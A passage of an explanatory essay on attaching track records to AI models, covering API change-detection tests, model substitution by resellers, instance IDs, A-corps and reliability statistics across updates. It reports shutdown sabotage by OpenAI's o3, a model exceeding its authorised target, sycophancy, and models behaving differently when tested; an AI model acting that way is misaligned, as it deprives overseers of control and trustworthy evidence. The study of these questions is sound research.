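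For example, suppose only two tokens matter. The probability of the first falls from 0.50 to 0.40, so its log probability falls from −0.69 to −0.92. The probability of the second rises from 0.30 to 0.40, so its log probability rises from −1.20 to −0.92. The differences are 0.22 and 0.29, and S is about 0.26. The shuffles show whether this is large compared with how much the numbers usually fluctuate.

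To evaluate the test, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They compared each altered version with its original, and the originals with themselves. On average, an altered version gave a larger S than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. A test with 100 algebra questions reached 87.8%, and an earlier method that compares longer texts reached 67.0%. The one-letter test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changes the weights far less, but so did the other methods.

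At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running it every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $332 for the algebra test. Low cost matters because an occasional audit would miss a change that lasts four days.

Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as one provider offers it. Because they had no confirmed record of when changes occurred, they set a strict threshold for flagging one. They found 37 suspected changes. None was among the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed, and one was at xAI. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, mostly at companies that host other developers' models.

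The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without those details, the test gives a customer a reason to doubt that old results still apply, but it can't show whether the provider replaced the model or only its graphics cards, or whether the answers are now better or worse. *You've Changed* (2025) describes the same limit for a test that works from generated text, but suggests that a developer whose product suddenly malfunctions can use the test to learn whether the underlying model is a likely cause.

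The one-letter test also has blind spots:

- It needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, would return.
- It looks at one token, so it can miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner.
- It can miss rare faults. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, ten requests have only an 8% chance of including even one of them.
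- A provider can interfere. It could recognise the test prompt and return old numbers, or refuse very short requests. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

Chauvin and colleagues think that a provider caught cheating the test would damage its reputation more than one caught making an undisclosed update. That seems plausible for a large company with many customers who read the news. But someone would have to run a second kind of test to catch the cheating, because the first would show nothing.

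A newer method from Chauvin and others, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), doesn't need log probabilities. It searches for "border inputs", prompts that leave the model so close to a tie between different outputs that a tiny change to the model alters which one appears. It then sends these prompts repeatedly and checks whether the mix of answers changes. In laboratory tests it performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only text. This makes it possible to monitor many more APIs. But any test of an API would have missed all three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, because Anthropic made them in the product and the API stayed the same.

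### Is it the model on the label?

A test that compares an endpoint with its own past can't detect that a provider has run the wrong model from the start. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detecting this as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor assumes that the answers come from the advertised model and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. A good test rarely flags an honest provider, usually catches a dishonest one, and still works when the provider tries to defeat it.

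The simplest approach is to compare answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) measures how similar the answers are within each set and across the two sets, which should be about the same if both sets come from the same model. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. In summer 2024 the team applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 served something different from Meta's published weights.

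*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to generate many answers to the same prompt, typically 100, and ranks the API's answer among them by how likely the copy is to produce it. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, an honest provider's answers should be spread evenly across the ranks. If they cluster at one end, they may have come from another model. Single, ordinary-looking questions are also harder for a provider to recognise as a test than the same prompt sent repeatedly.

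Both tests can be unreliable when honest hosts use different settings. Two hosts may run the same weights with a different temperature (which controls how often the software picks a less likely token), different penalties for repetition or a different default prompt. A dishonest host may send only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for this situation. The test is based on the idea that an honest setting shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model adds a few answers that look very strange.

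Mei and colleagues' auditor sends 200 prompts and runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising the answer is under that model. The answer's score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which its surprise exceeds the amount expected for the model's own writing. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which corrects for most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The limit for that count comes from simulating honest providers with a range of settings. In the experiments, it was between five and eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

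On 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In simulations of a host that replaces 10% of its answers with those of a cheaper or older model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, original model and type of request. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

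When answers were long, the test caught substitution by the previous release of Qwen, as served on the developer's own platform, at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from that older release. This case matters for reputation because a new release often earns its standing by improving on the one before. The test also mistakes other changes for substitution. It flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues report that the two older tests, when they had to tolerate the same range of settings from honest hosts, caught no cases in which 10% of answers came from a substitute. The researchers work for a company and adapted the older tests themselves, so an independent comparison could turn out differently.

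All of these methods need a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can get one for Qwen or Gemma, but only Anthropic has the weights of Claude. For closed models, an outsider can use fingerprinting, which compares an API's answers with the known response patterns of many models and picks the closest match. One such tool, LLMmap, uses handwritten questions whose answers differ a lot between models but hardly change when the same model is slightly modified. It could therefore tell a cheap model from an expensive one, but it is poorly suited to detecting that OpenAI has retrained GPT-4o. Other researchers use related methods to test whether models share a common ancestor.

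*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies fingerprinting to "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but the answers it returned matched those of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. The same reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and delivered what looked like Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini but seemed to serve a version of Qwen.

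A customer of the first reseller who complains that GPT-5 is stupid will be sincerely mistaken. The complaint adds to GPT-5's record even though the customer may never have used it, and OpenAI can't fix the problem by improving GPT-5. A fingerprint is good evidence of this kind of fraud when the models are as different as these two. It is weaker evidence against a determined cheat, because services can fake a fingerprint, as shown in a 2026 study that Mei and colleagues cite.

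### What providers could prove

A provider that wanted its record to count could supply better evidence than outsiders can collect, such as a cryptographic proof with each answer that a particular set of weights produced it. Chauvin and colleagues mention one such system, zkLLM, which takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, far too slow for a commercial service. Another, TOPLOC, needs much less computation because it records a compact summary of the model's internal calculations that a checker can compare with a new run.

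A provider can make checking easier by sharing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices among tokens. A checker with the same seed and weights can then repeat a request and expect nearly the same answer, instead of having to compare large samples. A developer that keeps its weights secret would have to let a trusted auditor do this. With hardware attestation, the checker doesn't need the weights, because a secure chip issues a signed statement of which software and weights it has loaded. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker and know which signature belongs to which version.

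All of these arrangements depend on the provider's cooperation, so they are more useful to honest companies that want to be believed than to customers of a shadow API. A provider would also have to decide how much the proof should cover. A proof that covered only the weights of Opus 4.6 would have remained valid throughout March and April 2026, even on the days when Claude Code was deleting the model's reasoning.

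## What should a track record attach to?

Suppose two companies sell bookkeeping products, Tally and Folio, that run the same fixed version of a language model. An auditor gives each product the same 1,000 ledgers. Tally gets the depreciation wrong in 80 of them and Folio in 4, because Tally's system prompt contains an out-of-date tax table. If the auditor publishes one combined record for the model, it will show errors in 84 of 2,000 ledgers, or 4.2%, which is about half of Tally's error rate and ten times Folio's.

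The auditor could attach the errors to something else, such as Tally's configuration, the company that sells Tally or the developer that trained the model. Three tests help with the choice:

- Does the unit's past behaviour predict its future behaviour?
- Can outsiders identify it?
- Does a penalty on it reach something that can respond?

The table applies the tests to eight units. The operator is whoever sets up a model for a particular use, here Tally's maker. A legal entity is anything that can legally own property and be sued, such as a company. One company can be the operator, developer and legal entity at once.

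| Unit | Predicts future behaviour? | Outsiders can identify it? | Penalty reaches something that can respond? | Where it puts Tally's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | During its task, but rarely afterwards | Only if the provider issues an ID | Only while it runs, and only if it learns of the penalty | On conversations that are mostly over |
| Weights | Yes, when the surrounding software is similar | Yes, with a published file or a dated name that the provider honours | No, because fixed weights cannot change | On both products |
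| Configuration | Better than any other unit, until someone changes it | Rarely, because prompts and routing are usually private | Through whoever maintains it | On Tally alone |
| Character | Perhaps for manner, much less for accuracy | By its style, which others can imitate | No clear target | On every product that sounds the same |
| Lineage | Weakly, because each new model may differ | Roughly, from family names | Through the developer's next model | On older and newer models that never received the tax table |
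| Operator | For its habits, such as how it tests prompts | Yes, if it gives its name | Yes, it can lose customers and fix the product | On Tally's maker and its other products |
| Developer | For broad habits across its models | Yes, if the product names its model | Yes, but it cannot edit an operator's prompt | On the company that trained the model |
| Legal entity | While its management and methods stay similar | Yes, from a public register | Yes, up to what it can lose | On the company that customers can sue |

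### Two scores for one model

A test from September 2026 shows how much the software around a model can change the model's record. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each stage of a game to the model and controls what the model can carry forward.

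According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

These were Astra's best scores with each harness, and they came from different effort settings. At high effort, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Effort affected scores much more with the Standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than with the Provider Adapter, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than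 with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

The weights matter too. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%, which is a very large gap. News reports compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored with a different harness. TNW admits that it also made this comparison without mentioning the difference.

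ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its provider's tools. It plans to publish both kinds of result with labels. Readers can then choose the result that matches their intended use, which they couldn't do with an average.

Records of conduct need the same labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", while Astra never did. Customers who use Sol with those safeguards may see a lower rate.

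### An ID for every instance

The auditor does not have to choose one unit in advance. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance, which they define roughly as one user's chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and include or link to other information, such as safety documents and past incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's history.

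The identifier would have one part for the system and another for the instance. People could look up incidents involving a single instance, a single user, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 in hospitals, or every version of GPT-4. They could also search for instances whose system prompts had something in common. In Tally's case, that search would find every instance that received the old tax table and leave out Folio.

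Chan and colleagues also suggest rules for changes and copies:

- If the underlying model changes, the system part of the identifier changes.
- A fine-tuned model gets a new system identifier, with a link to the original.
- If a user reopens a saved conversation, it keeps its ID, because its earlier incidents may still be relevant.
- If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to their common ancestor.

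The links could help investigators. In one scenario, an agent starts several others, through different providers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records the agents' IDs, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

The scheme makes instances identifiable, but most stop running too soon to be good units for a reputation. Chan and colleagues expect an instance's incident history to become more useful as agents run for longer. An attacker could also alter an ID in transit, invent one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption, digital signatures and tools that bind an ID to an output protect against these attacks, but they don't guarantee that the attached information is correct. For example, by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes the system's safety.

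Users can avoid the links by copying an old conversation into a new one, and people who run models on their own machines have no provider to issue an ID. IDs could also help companies track users across services. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

### How much change should end a record?

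A track record attached to Tally's configuration is a good guide until Tally's maker edits the prompt. Hu and colleagues would reset an agent's record after a change, but they left open how large a change must be to require a reset. A reset makes little sense if the maker has only corrected a spelling mistake.

In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) argues that an AI system can remain the same system when its parts change, depending on what it does and how well it keeps certain commitments. Ferrario calls the list of commitments the system's trustworthiness profile. It might include a minimum accuracy, a limit on unequal error rates between groups, and a maximum amount of downtime.

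Let τ(t) be the system's overall level of trustworthiness at time t. Ferrario's criterion treats the system at times t₁ and t₂ as the same if it has the same function and the same profile at both times, and

τ(t₁) = τ(t₂).

In a simple example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is from 70% to just under 90%, and 0 below 70%. Ferrario uses the same approach to compare two systems at one time. Tally is right about 92% of the ledgers and Folio about 99.6%, so both have a level of 1 and count as the same depreciation calculator. If the commitment were 95% accuracy, they would count as different systems. Their shared weights make no difference in either case.

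This approach can stop people from relying on a record that no longer applies. Ferrario imagines two hospitals that buy copies of the same tool for detecting bone fractures. One hospital retrains its copy often on varied data, while the other retrains less often and checks the results poorly. The copies start identical but become different systems, though a surgeon may tell patients they are the same. Good results at the first hospital are then weak evidence about the second hospital's copy.

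But Ferrario's criterion would be a poor rule for ending a track record. Ferrario holds that a system eventually ceases to exist if its level of trustworthiness drops, though small fluctuations need not change the level, and that restoring the level creates a new system. In one example, a bug makes a fitness app's advice worse for some users, and engineers replace the model to restore the app's old standard. Ferrario thinks this gives the company some justification for relaunching the app as a new product. If ratings followed this rule, the old record would end when the app got worse, and the repaired app would start with a clean one. But people choosing an app would want to know about both the failure and the repair.

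The trustworthiness profile is still useful for deciding which changes matter. After editing the prompt, Tally's maker could run the auditor's 1,000 ledgers through Tally again. If its accuracy hasn't changed, the depreciation record remains relevant. The maker would need other tests to make the same claim about Tally's letters to the tax office.

### Recognising a character

Users rarely see a model's configuration, but many feel they can recognise a model by its manner. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) suggests that people who say this about an unfamiliar answer may be recognising a way of conducting a conversation, such as looking for the point on which an argument depends and drawing attention to it. People can recognise this without knowing which model, process or conversation produced the answer.

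Loi compares this to recognising a new guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour, even though another guitarist could have played it. Similarly, another model or a human can imitate Claude, and Claude can write in another style if a user asks, so characters and systems don't match one to one.

Loi does not claim that people have shown they can do this reliably. A proper test would hide the brand, remove Claude's favourite phrases, and check whether judges still agreed on unfamiliar tasks. Even if they passed, a familiar manner would be weak evidence of accuracy. Tally and Folio could sound identical while Tally made 20 times as many mistakes. Character matters more to users of AI companions because, as Loi suggests, people may become attached to a continuing character even when it is unclear whether the same system is behind it.

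Character is one of six ways of drawing the boundary of an AI "self" that Douglas and colleagues describe in *The Artificial Self* (2026):

- The weights.
- The instance, meaning one conversation and its context.
- The collective of all instances running at the same time.
- The lineage of related models that keep some continuity of character.
- The character, which more than one set of weights could produce.
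- The situated system, meaning the model with its prompts, tools and memory.

Douglas and colleagues gave models prompts describing these boundaries and compared how the models behaved. Changing the boundary could affect a model's behaviour as much as changing its goals. Models generally preferred coherent descriptions of themselves, but different models favoured different boundaries. In another experiment, a model's description of itself shifted with its conversation partner's assumptions about it, even when the conversation had been about something else. A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, tried mixtures of coherent and self-contradictory descriptions and disputes that a description has to be coherent to be stable.

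Loi notes that these experiments do not show which boundary is correct. But the boundary a model adopts could affect whether a penalty deters it. A model that identifies with its weights might resist replacement by a successor, while one that identifies with its lineage might not.

Arbel and colleagues cite shutdown experiments by Palisade Research that support the same conclusion. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when asked to let "the machine" be shut down than when asked to let itself be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. An operator who threatens to delete an instance therefore cannot assume that the model will treat the deletion as a loss.

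### Who, or what, should face the penalty?

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin from thick identity. Thin identity links an AI system's action to a human whom the law can hold responsible. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty can interfere with those goals.

They illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user asks Claude to improve a home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7 and sends small Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the version of Claude that approved the route. Investigators can't easily find a responsible human, or even decide how many AI agents took part.

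Thin identity is enough in Tally's case because a person at the company put the old table in the prompt, and the company can replace it. Thick identity would matter more if an agent had chosen the table on its own to pursue some goal, and no human could reasonably have checked.

The proposed A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run, is meant to provide both kinds of identity. Each A-corp would have a unique number and publicly registered owners. An AI manager would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to give other agents limited permissions, called tokens. One agent might inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check the token before accepting a payment, without needing to know whether the agent was the same one as yesterday.

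Investigators could trace each action from its token to the A-corp and its owners. The law would treat everything done with a valid token as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not escape liability by blaming a rogue agent. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp's managing agents to share control only with agents that have the same goals. If they do, the A-corp becomes a thick unit without anyone having to decide where one agent ends and another begins.

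Arbel and colleagues answer several objections:

- **AI systems are only tools.** They reply that agents already make many decisions that no human reviews.
- **Limited liability would protect careless owners.** Owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. But courts could go after their other assets if the A-corp had too little money or was a cover for fraud, and lawmakers could remove the limit if it caused problems.
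- **Agents could create a new A-corp for every task.** Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and funding, and the disruption to the business, to discourage this.
- **Criminals would benefit.** The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms for this reason. Arbel and colleagues think registered A-corps would make misconduct easier to trace, and that governments could require them for access to markets and computing power.

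These replies are predictions about an institution that does not yet exist. If registering an A-corp is cheap, for example, the cost will not stop agents from creating thousands of them.

The A-corp is also better for assigning responsibility than for predicting what a particular model will do. It could replace Claude with Qwen and keep its number, key and record. That record could still show how well its managers choose and supervise agents, much as a law firm's reputation can survive changes of staff. But a valid token proves who authorised an action without identifying the weights that carried it out.

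### Choosing a unit for each purpose

A shop choosing between Tally and Folio needs a record of each configuration. If the makers won't publish their prompts, a reviewer can at least report the product, the model version and the date of the test. A company choosing a model for its own software needs results for the same weights in many products, listed by product. It could learn from Tally's errors that the model will apply an outdated table if the prompt contains one.

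For a new model with no results of its own, buyers must rely on its lineage and developer, which are weaker evidence. An investigator reconstructing one mistake needs the instance and its logs. A customer who wants compensation needs the name of a legal entity with enough money to pay.

Whoever could have prevented the error should be disciplined, and comparing configurations can help identify them. Tally's high error rate and Folio's low one suggest that Tally's maker caused the problem. If Folio and other products with different prompts also failed in 8% of ledgers, the developer would be the more likely cause.

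## How much does a clean record prove, and how much survives an update?

Suppose that Folio, the more accurate of the two bookkeeping products, also pays its customers' bills and has made 3,000 payments without sending money to the wrong account. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If it misdirected one payment in 10,000 on average, it would have a 74% chance of making 3,000 payments without misdirecting any.

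### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that Folio misdirects any one payment. If the payments are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and

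p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on Folio's failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, after 3,000 clean payments and 3 in a million after 1,000,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The limit is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. But a limit of 0.1% isn't very reassuring for a product that makes 10,000 payments a day, because at that rate it would misdirect ten of them daily.

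A post in the mailing-list thread *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) cites a rule of thumb from Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher. After n hours without a failure, there is about a 50% chance of a failure in the next n hours. A simple calculation gives the same figure for Folio. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the first payment, then after n successful payments the chance that the next n all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half when n is 3,000.

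The rule of three can overstate a record's strength if the trials are not independent. Folio's 3,000 payments might be 100 to each of 30 suppliers. If Folio always pays a supplier correctly once it has the right account number, the record contains only 30 separate tests, and the upper limit is about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independence leads to optimistic claims about safety-critical software. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious limits without that assumption.

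A record can also be clean because nobody noticed the failures. If customers notice only one misdirected payment in ten, the upper limit on the rate of misdirected payments after 3,000 payments without a complaint is 1%, ten times what it would be if customers noticed every one.

### Many copies with the same faults

Copies of a model can collect evidence much faster than older safety-critical systems could. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. One such system, tested continuously, would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. With ten systems running side by side, the average wait for the first failure would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 it would be 114 years.

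Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten such systems at once. If a provider could run a million copies of a model, the average wait for a failure would fall to about 14 months, but one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Someone would also have to check the copies' answers, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

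Pooling results works because the copies have the same weights, but they therefore also have the same faults. Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear. Butler and Finelli explain that failures seem random because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. If an input that triggers a fault reaches every copy on the same day, they may all fail together.

Suppose that Folio's copies make 10,000 payments a day, and that they all misread account numbers whenever the banks change the format of their payment files. If the format changes on one day in 1,000, Folio will misdirect an average of ten payments a day, the same as if each payment had an independent 0.1% chance of failing. But instead of about ten failures every day, there will be 10,000 on one day in 1,000 and none on the rest.

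After 100 clean days, Folio will have made a million clean payments, and the rule of three will seem to limit its failure rate to 3 in a million. But the record covers only 100 days. By the same rule, the chance of a format change on a given day could be as high as 3/100, or 3%, and so could the average failure rate, which is 10,000 times the first limit. Running more copies would not help, because only more days, or a deliberate test with a new format, can show what happens when the format changes.

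Some errors occur in only one copy, since the random choice of words can lead one copy to make a mistake that another avoids. Running the model twice and comparing the answers can catch such errors. If two copies each fail on 0.1% of payments and their failures are independent, both will fail on one payment in a million. But if a shared fault causes all the failures, both will fail on the same one payment in 1,000, and the second copy adds no protection.

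Using different models may work better, but it's hard to know how much better. Engineers have tried something similar with ordinary software by having separate teams write versions of the same system. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can assume such versions fail independently. At very low failure rates, experiments to confirm it would take too long. A company that has GPT check Claude's payments therefore can't justify multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

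### Carrying the evidence over an update

Folio's maker now replaces the model with a newer version. Under the strict rule recommended in the mailing-list post, the maker would have to repeat the tests unless it could formally show that the change cannot affect reliability. Nobody knows how to show this for a retrained language model, so the rule would discard the whole record. But the old record still seems relevant if the new version does the same job and its developer was trying to improve it.

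One way to use the old record is to look for a trend. Reliability growth models, which Butler and Finelli examine, use a program's failure rates after earlier repairs to predict its failure rate after the latest one. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed, 11% with two removed, 0.26% with three and 0.08% with six. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates, and the rate along that line fell by a factor of about four with each repair.

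The line predicts a next rate of 0.006%, about a twelfth of the last one. That looks optimistic, because each of the last three repairs cut the rate by less than half, and the average depends heavily on the first few repairs, which had much larger effects. Trends are even less reliable for language models, because retraining can change behaviour the developer did not mean to touch.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use a more cautious method that doesn't need a trend. Let p_A be the old system's failure rate and c the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. A cautious assessor assumes that if the new system is no worse, it is exactly as bad as the old one, and that if it is worse, it fails every time. The new system's expected failure rate is then at most

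c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c.

Suppose the old version of Folio fails at most 0.1% of the time and its maker is 95% sure that the new version is no worse. The formula gives an upper limit of 5.1%, about 50 times the old limit. Almost all of the new limit comes from the 5% chance that the new version is worse.

It is hard to believe that the maker would release a version that misdirects every payment. Suppose instead that a worse version would fail 5% of the time. The expected failure rate is then up to

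0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.095% + 0.25% = 0.345%.

This is still about three and a half times the old limit, and 72% of it comes from doubt about the update. A longer record for the old version would help very little, because even if that version never failed, the doubt would leave an expected failure rate of up to 0.25%. Raising confidence in the update from 95% to 99% would help more, lowering the total to 0.15%.

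Testing the new version reduces the doubt directly. If it passes n tests in a row, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is the worse kind:

0.05 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.999ⁿ).

| Clean tests of the new version | Chance that it is worse | Expected failure rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.35% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.10% |

On their own, 100 clean tests would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Combined with the old record, they support an expected failure rate of about 0.1%. The tests help because a version that fails 5% of the time would be unlikely to pass all 100. A small decline in reliability is much harder to rule out. If a worse version would fail 0.5% of the time, 100 clean tests would lower the chance that the new version is worse from 5% to only 3.4%.

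Littlewood and colleagues also allow for doubt about the old system. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most 0.1% of the time and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate for the new system is then 11%. Ten clean tests of the new system reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. But no number of clean tests can bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has not claimed that the old system was any better than that, and the new one may be only as good. To get a lower figure, the assessor must be able to say how likely it is that the old system failed much less often than 0.1% of the time, or even had no faults.

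Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to start with an assessor's beliefs about the old system's failure rate and update them as the new system passes tests, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The new system may be better than a bad old system by just enough to pass many tests, and no better than a good one. Clean tests then rule out mediocre failure rates more slowly than this shortcut assumes. For one set of starting beliefs in which the average failure rate is about 0.1%, the shortcut gives an expected rate of 0.8 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean tests, while a cautious method that allows for this possibility gives 1.4 in 10,000.

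An old record doesn't always reduce the amount of testing needed. In one example, the assessor's confidence that the update is no worse than the old system, c, is 90%. The cautious method then needs 100,000 clean runs to support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 9,000. The usual calculation, which ignores the old system and requires 99% confidence, needs only 40,394. If the assessor is certain that the update is no worse, the cautious method needs 100,000 runs to support a lower rate of about 1 in 38,000, while the usual calculation needs 175,000. The two methods don't support exactly the same kind of claim, but the comparison shows how much the benefit of an old record depends on c.

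### Where could 95% confidence come from?

Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which practitioners have put a number on their confidence that an update has not made a system worse. For bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious figure, because programmers more often make a program better than worse. Adding safety checks to an otherwise unchanged system justifies more confidence, though the checks could introduce faults of their own.

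A developer's history of updates could be used to estimate how often its updates make things worse, but the history would have to be long. By the rule of three, a developer would need 60 updates in a row without a decline to be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of its updates make things worse. At one update a month, this would take five years, and the developer's methods might change in that time.

Behaviour can also get much better or much worse from one version of an AI model to the next. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised targets far better than one would have expected from GPT-5.6 Sol's record, while the April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. An assessor therefore needs to decide how confident to be about each kind of behaviour separately, because a model can improve at arithmetic while becoming worse at disagreeing with its user.

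The new version's record can also be evidence about the old one. If the new version of Folio misreads a certain kind of invoice, the old version may have the same fault but never have processed such an invoice. Littlewood and colleagues want to extend their method to cover this and to combine evidence from several past versions.

Driverless cars raise the same problem when an operator updates their software. Suppose an operator reports 30 million miles without a fatal crash, driven by ten software releases, of which the latest has driven one million. If all the miles count equally, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate is one per 10 million miles, but this assumes that all ten releases are equally safe. If only the latest release's miles count, the limit is 30 times higher, at three per million miles, because the earlier miles are ignored as evidence of its safety.

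An operator could report the miles for each release separately and explain why it believes each release was no worse than the one before. Readers could then decide how much weight to give the older miles. Littlewood's group has extended its method to autonomous vehicles in a collaboration with Intel, according to the entry for *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced* in the UK's 2021 assessment of university research.

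All these calculations assume that people know when an update happened. If the update was silent, they also have to judge from the outcomes whether the system has changed.

### Easy tasks and harder conditions

A record is also weaker than it looks if the past tasks were easier than the future ones. Suppose that 999,900 of Folio's million clean payments were for less than $100 and the other 100 were for more than $100,000. The upper limit is 3 in a million for all payments but 3% for the large ones. If large payments involve unusual contracts or attract more fraud, the full record is weak evidence that Folio will handle them correctly, because almost all of it comes from small payments.

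Littlewood and colleagues point out that moving the same software to a new setting is mathematically equivalent to replacing the software in the same setting. The assessor needs confidence that the new conditions are no harsher than the old ones. They mention the inertial platform of the Ariane IV rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane V because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would be no harder on it. Similarly, a model's record with one company's tidy ledgers may be weak evidence of how it will handle another company's scanned receipts.

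Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. If so, even a long series of clean tests may not predict how they will behave in use.

### Choosing which record to publish

In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, said an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 in Chatbot Arena's blind votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version ranked second, while the standard version later ranked 32nd.

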